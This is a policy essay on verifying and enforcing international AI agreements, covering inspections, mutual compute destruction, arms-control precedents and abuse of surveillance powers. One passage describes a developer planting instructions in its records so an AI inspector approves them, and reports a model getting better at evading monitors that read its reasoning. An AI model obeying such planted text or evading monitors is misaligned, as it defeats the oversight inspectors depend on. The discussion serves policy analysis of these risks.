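Voluntary inspections have other limits. In an earlier METR pilot, companies could leave without the public being told, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In November 2026 OpenAI let in evaluators from four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence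 to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Inspectors also have to protect what they learn. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public AI models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. International inspectorates attract more powerful attackers. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them trying to hack the OPCW's network from a car parked next door. An AI inspectorate holding secrets from every leading company would be an even more tempting target.

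### A small number of sites, and AI inspectors

Defenders reply that an AI inspectorate's job would be easier than the IAEA's in some ways. Because a few huge data centres hold so many of the chips, inspectors could concentrate on 100 sites and visit each several times a year instead of relying on a random sample. The earlier sampling example would then apply only to smaller sites.

They could also combine several ways of checking. Baker and colleagues describe their six methods as largely independent. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were fully independent, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. A determined government could make several fail together, for example by hiding a data centre and controlling everyone who worked there. But it would have to keep the violation hidden from very different kinds of people and instruments.

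AI could take over much of the inspectors' routine work. The IAEA (2025) is already developing AI tools for its safeguards. In a data centre, AI systems could compare millions of log entries with power readings and send human inspectors only the mismatches. The agency could also update these systems as training methods changed, which would help if it could not hire enough leading researchers.

AI inspectors might ease the conflict over secrecy. A model that both governments had examined could read a company's code and records on a sealed computer and report only its verdict. The governments would then erase the model's memory, so it would not retain trade secrets as a human inspector would.

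The two governments would have to trust the model, however, and current methods for checking a model's intentions are unreliable. A developer could also hide instructions in its own records that cause the model to approve those records. In some tests in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Inspectors could reduce the danger by using several models from different countries and checking a sample of their verdicts by hand. These checks would require experts who understood the evidence well enough to notice when the models were wrong.

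## Judging violations and enforcing the rules

Suppose inspectors compare a data centre's power readings with its records and find that 40% of its computing is missing from the declaration. The cause could be a faulty meter, careless bookkeeping or a forbidden training run. Someone has to decide which it is, and if it is a forbidden run, someone has to stop it. A regime can fail even when violations are found, if governments do nothing about them.

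### When the evidence is unclear

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly drastic steps for ambiguous findings. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation. If that did not satisfy them, they could re-run more of the site's work or interview more of its staff. Next, with the operator's cooperation, they could see information the regime normally withholds from them. The sealed computers might release a few pages of detail instead of just a verdict, and eventually inspectors might read the company's code themselves. In an emergency, they could demand that the operator turn off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

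A pause would be costly but bearable for a large company. If an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, turning off 100,000 of them for a week would cost about $34 million in lost rent. The pause would not affect any chips the company had failed to declare.

A country could also commit a string of small violations, each too doubtful to punish. Suppose inspectors find ten unrelated anomalies and think each has a 30% chance of being a violation. The chance that none of them is a violation is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could respond to doubtful cases with part of the normal penalty, so that a country would not gain from this strategy.

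They also note that studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission where the parties can raise suspicions. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972, but it could not make either side admit anything. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a part of Siberia where a treaty on missile defence prohibited it. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989. The delay did little harm because the radar never went into operation, but an AI developer could complete many training runs in six years.

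### Disputes under Plan A

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A only half a deal because it does not set out how the American and Chinese governments would decide what to forbid. In the plan's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning while it works. Tests done before release would reveal much less about its later behavior. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, so the US president calls Xi Jinping. They threaten each other and bargain until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

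The critic asks whether the plan would mean regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Governments usually sign agreements to avoid this kind of bargaining, and the critic cites the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure as an example. That example also shows how fragile such procedures are. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, so the organisation has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A country that loses a case can now avoid a binding result by appealing.

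In the discussion below the critique, the critic contrasts dangerous AI progress with a missile launch. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side's radars can detect an attack, and each side knows that the other's can too. The critic asks readers to imagine that the only warning of a nuclear attack came from a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, who concluded that one might have begun. Leaders would trust deterrence much less, and they are in roughly that position with AI.

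Missile warnings are less reliable than this contrast suggests. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. But ground radars would have settled the question within minutes, whereas experts could study a new training method for months and still disagree about how dangerous it is. The contrast applies less to the MIRI agreement's limit on training runs, because inspectors can check how many operations a run used without agreeing on what makes an AI dangerous.

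Plan A still favors this loose bargaining over no agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo explained how it might work in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States would respond to a moderately worrying Chinese project with ordinary pressure such as tariffs. It would threaten to destroy chips only over something it feared more than losing its own chips. Kokotajlo expects hundreds of officials on each side to be in constant contact, as American and Soviet officials were during the Second World War.

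He also said the planners' "number one concern" is that regulators will approve something dangerous. They hope open research will reduce this risk, because a company's rivals could study its work and would have a strong incentive to point out the dangers. Kokotajlo compares the rivals to opposing lawyers. But a court also has a judge whose decision binds both sides, and Plan A has nobody in that role.

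### Mutually assured compute destruction

If bargaining fails, Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction, which lets the United States and China destroy each other's new data centres. Kokotajlo describes two methods, which the countries could combine. Each country's chips could stop working unless the rival government regularly supplied a code. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China built its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and Kokotajlo expects the people inside to destroy the chips first. He thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres near Washington.

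The planners want this threat because Plan A keeps adding chips while holding back progress on algorithms. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much AI compute as in 2030 by 2033, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year with the chips of 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. If the deal broke down with those chips still running, the race would be far more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A.

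A false alarm would be extremely expensive. If computing power keeps getting 30% cheaper each year, the equivalent of a $40,000 H100 will cost about $10,000 in four years. Replacing 100 million of them would then cost $1 trillion, and businesses that depended on them would also lose money. Withholding the codes would do less damage than seizing the buildings, provided the chips started again once the codes were restored, so it would make sense to withhold the codes first.

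In the newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman argues that data centres exposed to attack could make a crisis worse, because a government that expected to lose them might strike first. Nuclear powers can wait because they keep some weapons where an enemy cannot destroy them, but a data centre within a rival's reach has no such protection.

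Forethought's main worry is that nobody would dare to act on a real violation. The threat of retaliation would deter the country trying to enforce the rules, whereas in nuclear deterrence it deters the country that would break the peace. If the United States started a secret intelligence explosion, China could destroy the American data centres only by sacrificing its own.

The exchange would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. Forethought uses the plan's figures for 2040, which give China 20% of the world's AI compute and the United States 35%. But each country would keep older chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and the United States would have ten times as many of these as China. Destroying the new data centres would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to about a tenth. The critic of Plan A imagines China triggering the destruction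 anyway, to gain an advantage, because its economy might depend less on AI chips.

Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge and says they should be, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's chips over trade disputes. Accepting those costs makes sense if leaders are convinced that the violation could kill everyone or leave them powerless. Forethought doubts that this conviction would survive changes of president and pressure from industry. To stop the violator from quickly rebuilding, a government would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

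As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but also any person who might recognise a false alarm, as Petrov did.

Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For example, a chip could check for codes from five governments and stop only if three were missing. In the table, the accused government always refuses to act. Each of the others independently supports action in 90% of real violations and 10% of false alarms.

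| Governments that must approve | Chance of acting on a false alarm | Chance of acting on a real violation |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 10% | 90% |
| Both of two | 0% | 0% |
| Two of three | 1% | 81% |
| Three of five | 0.4% | 95% |

Plan A's mutual threat works like the arrangement in the first row. The arrangement in the last row is better on both counts, but allies tend to support each other, so their judgements would not really be independent. That arrangement would also let other countries outvote the United States or China, and the critic of Plan A doubts that either would accept that.

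### The MIRI agreement's council and penalties

Scher and colleagues provide the written procedures that Plan A lacks. A country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for an inspection, and the accused must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. These deadlines are short by the standards of arms control, but 10,000 hidden H100s could finish a run of 10^24 operations in about three days, before the explanation was due.

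If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, require the country to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree before it acted. Either could refuse an inspection of its own territory, and presumably block a finding against itself. MIRI modelled these inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it.

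If the council deadlocks over punishing one of its own members, the violator goes unpunished. A deadlock does less harm in other parts of the MIRI agreement. For example, a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so the run can't go ahead if they disagree.

MIRI would get around the veto by letting countries act on their own. Outside emergencies, they would start with measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China also have vetoes. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence could hack the project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to use no more force than necessary and state publicly what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or try to overthrow the government. The other members would agree in advance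 not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions, and the council would review it afterwards. If the attacker sat on the council, it could presumably veto any criticism.

Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects that right "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments deny that the article allows a country to strike first against a distant threat. Members could waive this objection among themselves, but a country outside the agreement could treat the bombing of its data centre as an act of war.

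A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches as a way to make leaving harder, but do not include them in the draft. They acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

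### The Baruch Plan, the Iran deal and New START

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because the Soviets would not accept it.

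The veto was only part of the disagreement. Stalin was already building a bomb and had little reason to trust an authority in which America's friends would have a majority. Dean Acheson, who had led the committee behind an earlier version of the plan, thought Baruch's demand for punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to drive the Soviets away. If a great power broke the rules, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the treaty said.

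The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal designed it so that no country could use its UN Security Council veto to protect Iran from renewed sanctions. Any government in the deal could complain that Iran was seriously violating it. If about five weeks of talks failed, UN sanctions would return after another 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so ensure that the sanctions returned.

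Inspection under the Iran nuclear deal worked. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, except that it twice briefly held slightly more heavy water than allowed. President Trump withdrew anyway in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. The deal had lasted barely two years, as Astral Codex Ten notes. Trump objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles, and inspections could not have resolved either objection.

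Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany did not trigger the return of UN sanctions until August 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The sanctions formally returned a month later under a procedure that Russia and China could not veto, but both countries refused to recognise them.

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The two countries carried out more than 300 in total before pausing them in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine. The United States declared that Russia was breaking the treaty and withheld some of its own data in return, but it had no way to compel Russia to admit inspectors. The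 treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

These agreements did not fail because inspectors missed a violation. The Baruch Plan never got as far as inspections, the United States left the Iran deal while inspections were working, and Putin announced his suspension in a speech. This supports the fear that governments will fail to act, or will stop wanting the agreement, much more than the fear that inspectors will fail to detect cheating. But Iraq's secret bomb programme shows that detection can fail too, and the record leaves out violations that nobody discovered.

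Governments do sometimes act successfully. In 2013 an American threat of air strikes helped persuade Syria to give up the chemical weapons it declared. But Syria was weak and in the middle of a civil war. An AI regime might have to punish the United States or China, and no arms-control agreement has forced a nuclear superpower to comply.

### Who gains from the agreement

Friedman argues that making compliance visible does not settle who gains from the deal. Both governments may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should keep the technological lead. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Those benefits could persuade Beijing to sign, but Washington is most likely to refuse them. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, China would see the deal as a way to contain China.

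Kokotajlo partly agrees. He calls the loss of America's lead in algorithms "a serious concession to China". The plan balances this by preserving an American advantage in compute, and he would leave the exact terms to negotiators. That is a reasonable way to start, but the balance would not stay fixed. A government that accepted the terms in 2029 might find by 2033 that its rival had gained more from them, even if inspectors had found no cheating.

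According to Friedman, the planners themselves estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6% a year if the risk is constant.

Friedman also thinks the planners misunderstand state capacity. A government can be good at one task and bad at another, and fear does not give it new abilities. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure. The United States has stronger legal institutions, but its president shares power with Congress and the courts. Outside experts could warn regulators that a project was dangerous but could not give them the legal authority to stop it.

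He would start with limited inspections, concessions that each side could reverse, and a third party to settle disputes. He also wants withdrawal periods and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. Legislation might have made it harder for Trump to leave the Iran deal, which the Senate never ratified. But the Senate ratified New START, and Putin still suspended it. A gradual approach would also take time, and in the planners' scenario superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if there were no deal.

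## Abuse by the governments and officials in charge

Critics fear that officials would turn the regime's powers on their opponents, on companies they dislike or on whole populations. A government that can shut down a forbidden training run could use the same power against a newspaper's AI service. In the worst case, the regime would help create a tyranny that nobody could end.

### Could a tyranny last for ever?

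The economist Bryan Caplan examined that case in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He asked why twentieth-century totalitarian governments did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China changed from within after Stalin and Mao died, as later leaders gave up much of the system. Caplan thinks free countries encouraged this by being richer and more inventive, because communist leaders could see how far they were falling behind.

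A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours to defeat or embarrass it, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. New technology might also make it less likely that a new leader would relax the system. Better surveillance would help keep doubters out of high office, and leaders who lived longer would be replaced less often.

Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He would lower the figure to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if that number fell to one.

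On these figures, most of the danger comes from having a single government, which neither the MIRI agreement nor Plan A would create. But if a monitoring regime made an eventual world government ten percentage points more likely, it would add about 2.5 points to the risk of lasting tyranny. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify their agreement. If lasting tyranny were as bad as extinction, the agreement would have to cut that 10% risk by a quarter to offset the added risk of tyranny.

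A regime could also weaken the pressure that competition between countries puts on governments, even if the world stayed politically divided. If every country must keep its AI below the same limit, a government that jails its best scientists falls less far behind its rivals than it would without the limit.

Caplan accepted that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without drastic action, but he thought people had often exaggerated how bad their problems were. MIRI's researchers would reply that they are not exaggerating, so the disagreement is largely about how dangerous AI is.

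Surveillance might also create some of the people it is supposed to catch. Responding to Bostrom's case for preventive policing, Ćirković argued in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024) that expanding surveillance could gradually produce totalitarian rule, which would radicalise more people and so increase the danger. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

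In the earlier example, 8,000 people worldwide were willing to destroy cities, and police who stopped 99.9% of them missed eight. If repression doubled the number to 16,000, the police would have to stop 99.95% to still miss only eight.

A novel is weak evidence that this would happen. Alan Krueger offers some support in *What Makes a Terrorist* (2007), where he found that terrorists come disproportionately from countries with few civil liberties. But counting chips in data centres is unlikely to radicalise many people. Ćirković also defends Bostrom against some critics and accepts that an unlucky world might need something like universal surveillance, but he would first map which technologies are dangerous and try to deradicalise potential attackers.

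### Catching cheats and preventing abuse

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind objects that Plan A's network taps and the ability to shut down most training would give governments new tools of repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him as saying that the horrors of the past came more often from states than from commerce, yet the planners worry mainly about the power of AI companies. He says the verification system is "basically designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse".

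American auditors in a Chinese data centre would look for hidden AI training runs. If the Chinese police used the same chips to identify dissidents, this could comply with every limit on AI development. In that case the auditors would have no reason to report it, and the US government might not want to risk the agreement by complaining.

The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that Plan A has "anti-authoritarian intent" but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He thinks they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments. He prefers outside audits of AI companies, with power spread among private organisations and governments.

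In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Naam is comparing the plan with an imaginary world in which AI races ahead and nothing goes badly wrong. He also objects to any comparison of limits on computing to fascism or communism. He argues that free countries have accepted far greater intrusions, including wartime controls, the war on drugs and Covid restrictions.

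Those precedents show that a country can restrict freedom severely without becoming a dictatorship. They are less reassuring about how governments use such powers, and Mowshowitz himself would like to reverse many of them. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very quickly, escape control and plausibly want to harm people.

### How American surveillance powers grew

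The history of American surveillance gives an idea of how officials might use a monitoring regime. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI demand business records that were relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 a secret court accepted the government's argument that this covered the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, because investigators might need to search them for a suspect's contacts. The National Security Agency collected the numbers, times and lengths of the calls, but not the conversations. Most Americans learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders.

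Analysts could examine records up to three steps from a suspect's number. If each person had called 75 others, the third step alone would include about 420,000 people.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. They had helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to Somali militants, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

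Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the telephone companies, where the NSA could still search them. The board reported in 2020 that the new system had cost $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has been much more useful. Since 2008 it has let the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Some of those messages are to or from Americans, and the FBI can search the collection using an American's name. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched for people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's killing. An analyst had also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying that foreigners might be trying to influence it. Only eight of the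 search terms were sufficiently connected to foreign influence.

The oversight board agreed in 2023 that the programme was valuable. But its majority found that the government had given little evidence that searching the collected data for information about Americans was useful, and wanted a court to approve those searches. In April 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote.

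Tighter rules can still make a large difference. The FBI searched Section 702 data for Americans about three million times in the year ending November 2021, but 57,000 times two years later, after it required agents to opt in to including that data in a search. The fall exaggerates the improvement, because more than half of the searches in the first year were for possible victims of one foreign hacking campaign.

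In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that an unnamed company was not the kind of communications provider that Section 702 covered. *The New York Times* reported that the dispute concerned a data centre. Two years later Congress broadened the definition to include many businesses with access to communications equipment. Legislators could broaden an AI inspection law in the same way once inspectors' equipment was in the building.

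### Interpol and critics abroad

An international regime could also help a government pursue people who had left the country. Police forces already cooperate through Interpol, which uses "red notices" to ask its members to locate a wanted person and, if their laws allow, arrest that person pending extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids it to act in political cases, but governments including Russia, Turkey and Bahrain have used it to pursue opponents, often by accusing them of ordinary crimes.

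Interpol issued about 1,400 red notices in 2001 and nearly 13,000 in 2016, partly because a new computer system made requests easier. Its staff could not examine that many requests carefully. Interpol then set up a team to review every notice before publication, and in 2017 it gave an independent commission the power to order deletions. It had already adopted a policy of withdrawing notices against refugees if the requests came from the countries they had fled.

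Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, spent 76 days in custody in Thailand from November 2018. Interpol cancelled Bahrain's notice within days of his arrest, but the Thai authorities kept holding him while Bahrain sought his return.

A government could abuse the MIRI agreement in a similar way. Because each member would outlaw the same research, a government could accuse an exiled computer scientist of doing it and ask other members for help. The scientist might struggle to disprove the charge, because the evidence would involve methods nobody was allowed to publish. Interpol's reforms suggest that independent reviewers should examine such accusations before other countries act on them.

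### Washington's power over AI models in 2026

The United States has shown how much power a government can have over AI without a monitoring regime. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, criticised overly burdensome regulation but told officials to create a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, it left the NSA's director to decide which models were covered and gave no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who would get early access.

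Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* explains that the order came in an unpublished letter and that the department never put anything about the episode in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

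Officials did have a security reason. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the government had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate before turning to export controls. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the company in an open letter.

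The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was aligned with American interests (Bove, 2026).

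OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and officials approved a wider release in July. That day the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme an involuntary approval system, and critics on the left share that view.

The framework remained secret. Officials described it privately to selected companies in August, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or say that it took place. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework.

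Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records in September. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy, saying that officials had no duty to broadcast something to everyone merely because it was unclassified. On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include the seven-page framework itself. To withhold the framework, the government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect and internal deliberations.

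Conner (2026), a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis. He notes that the public still does not know which models the framework covers, who can see it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. In the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he writes that a president could secretly give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

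There is no public evidence that the administration has done either. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were still in court. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted from caution, hostility or both.

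The shutdown also shows that the two main objections to a monitoring regime can apply at once. The government had enough power to cut off a product worldwide within hours, but its order was so badly suited to the problem that a restriction on foreigners also cut off Americans.

### What defenders say

The AI Futures Project argues that Plan A would add little to the powers governments already have. A president can use emergency production laws against an AI company or block its models with export controls, as happened to Anthropic. The project says the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that network taps would let the public and foreign governments see it too.

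This argument is stronger for shutting models down than for reading people's data. One reader replied that a president who uses the existing powers loses political support and that the government may lose in court. A permanent inspection system would make intervention easier and more routine, and it would give foreign officials access they do not have now.

The planners put more weight on openness, because the public could check the evidence behind any ban on research. They think openness would make it harder for a government to bully companies than it is today, and they cite the export controls on models as a decision that outsiders can't check. If the evidence had been public, independent experts could have judged whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

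Krier doubts that China's government would let the public see what its regulators were doing. The American record in 2026 is not encouraging either. One of the planners said that the plan could work with less than complete research transparency. That makes the plan more flexible, but governments could then drop much of its main protection against abuse while keeping control of the chips.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI also point out that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. But their main reply is that an unregulated race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

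If superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, this is a strong argument for accepting some risk of abuse. It does less to answer fears about present-day AI, which governments can already use to search recordings, messages and photographs. Stopping superintelligence would prevent dictatorships that depend on it. But the MIRI agreement would let people, including the police, keep using existing models, so governments would still have the tools for a more familiar kind of dictatorship.

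Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considers Plan A's threat of mutual destruction a big improvement on emergency powers that would let a few governments or companies cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. Whoever used Plan A's threat would lose chips too. He is unsure, however, whether superintelligence is near enough to justify the plan. The loss of chips would discourage abuse only of that threat, since a government could read its citizens' data without losing any.

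### Safeguards and how governments could remove them

The simplest safeguard is a law that allows inspectors only to count operations, so that they cannot lawfully read a journalist's requests. But the telephone programme showed how far government lawyers can stretch a word like "relevant", and a legislature can always change the law. Limits built into the equipment are harder to get around, because a chip that reports only a signed count does not reveal conversations, however a court interprets the law. A government could order different equipment, but this would take time and money, and foreign inspectors would probably notice.

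Courts can stop officials from acting without legal authority. Just Security argued after the June order that judges would quickly block compulsory licensing unless Congress had authorised it. Commerce relied on export-control law instead, and Anthropic complied the same evening. A company losing money every day may prefer a private settlement to a long lawsuit, especially if the same officials will review its next model.

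Secrecy makes it harder for ordinary people to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. The special surveillance court usually hears only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications, although it made officials change many others. An AI court would need an advocate for the people under inspection and a requirement to tell them about the inspection afterwards. These safeguards would do little for Chinese citizens, since the Communist Party controls the courts.

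A monitoring regime could also require several people or institutions to approve any access to private data. Adi Shamir showed how to do this mathematically in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Suppose the key that unlocks the data is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each key-holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about the key because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Designers can require three or more holders by using a curve instead of a line.

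The choice of key-holders matters more than the mathematics of the encryption. If three institutions would each approve an abusive request 20% of the time and decided independently, all three would approve it only 0.8% of the time. If all three answered to the same president, the figure could be close to 20%. The American and Chinese governments would be good at preventing each other's spying but poor at protecting each other's citizens. In a democracy, a judge, an opposition legislator and a privacy regulator would be better key-holders. But a determined government could replace them over time, or copy the data before it is encrypted and so not need the key.

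Publishing the criteria for government review would help expose favouritism. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their testing methods secret. The government could likewise publish the AI capabilities that trigger a review without explaining how it tests for them. Companies could then predict how officials should treat them and more easily show that a competitor had received special treatment.

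A government can stop publishing information much faster than it can replace a court. In June 2026 officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop issuing public assessments of models while they implemented the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Independent watchdogs are also vulnerable. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the oversight board that had reviewed the telephone programme, leaving the board without a quorum. Giving several countries copies of the evidence would make it harder to suppress, but Washington and Beijing might both prefer to keep some of it secret.

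An expiry date makes officials justify a power again instead of keeping it by default. The Atlantic Council article proposes that emergency orders against AI models lapse after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence. Officials would also have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before they acted and send it to Congress within 48 hours. These rules would still allow a quick response to a dangerous model.

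Expiry dates sometimes do end a power. The part of the Patriot Act that the NSA had used to collect telephone records lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to renew it. But Congress has repeatedly renewed Section 702, and when a law does expire, presidents can sometimes use another source of authority. When the main law behind American export controls expired in 2001, President Bush kept the controls in force under emergency powers, and his successors did the same until Congress passed a new law in 2018. That law is reportedly the one the Commerce Department used against Anthropic.

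## Monitoring compared with the alternatives

Safeguards can make abuse less likely but cannot rule it out, so the case for a monitoring regime depends on what would happen without one. Scott Alexander, introducing Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, says it is meant as a minimum standard for people to use when asking whether a rival vision leads to a better outcome. The alternatives also restrict some liberty and need capable governments.

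### Resilience and ordinary regulation

The most detailed alternative comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of it. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

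In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so they expect enforcement to become steadily more draconian. They also think nonproliferation makes society brittle. If everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw exposes them all, much as worms spread through computers running Windows in the 2000s. And if someone steals a restricted model, a country that relied on keeping it secret may have few other defences.

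In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it responds to predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal government through emergency powers or executive orders. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

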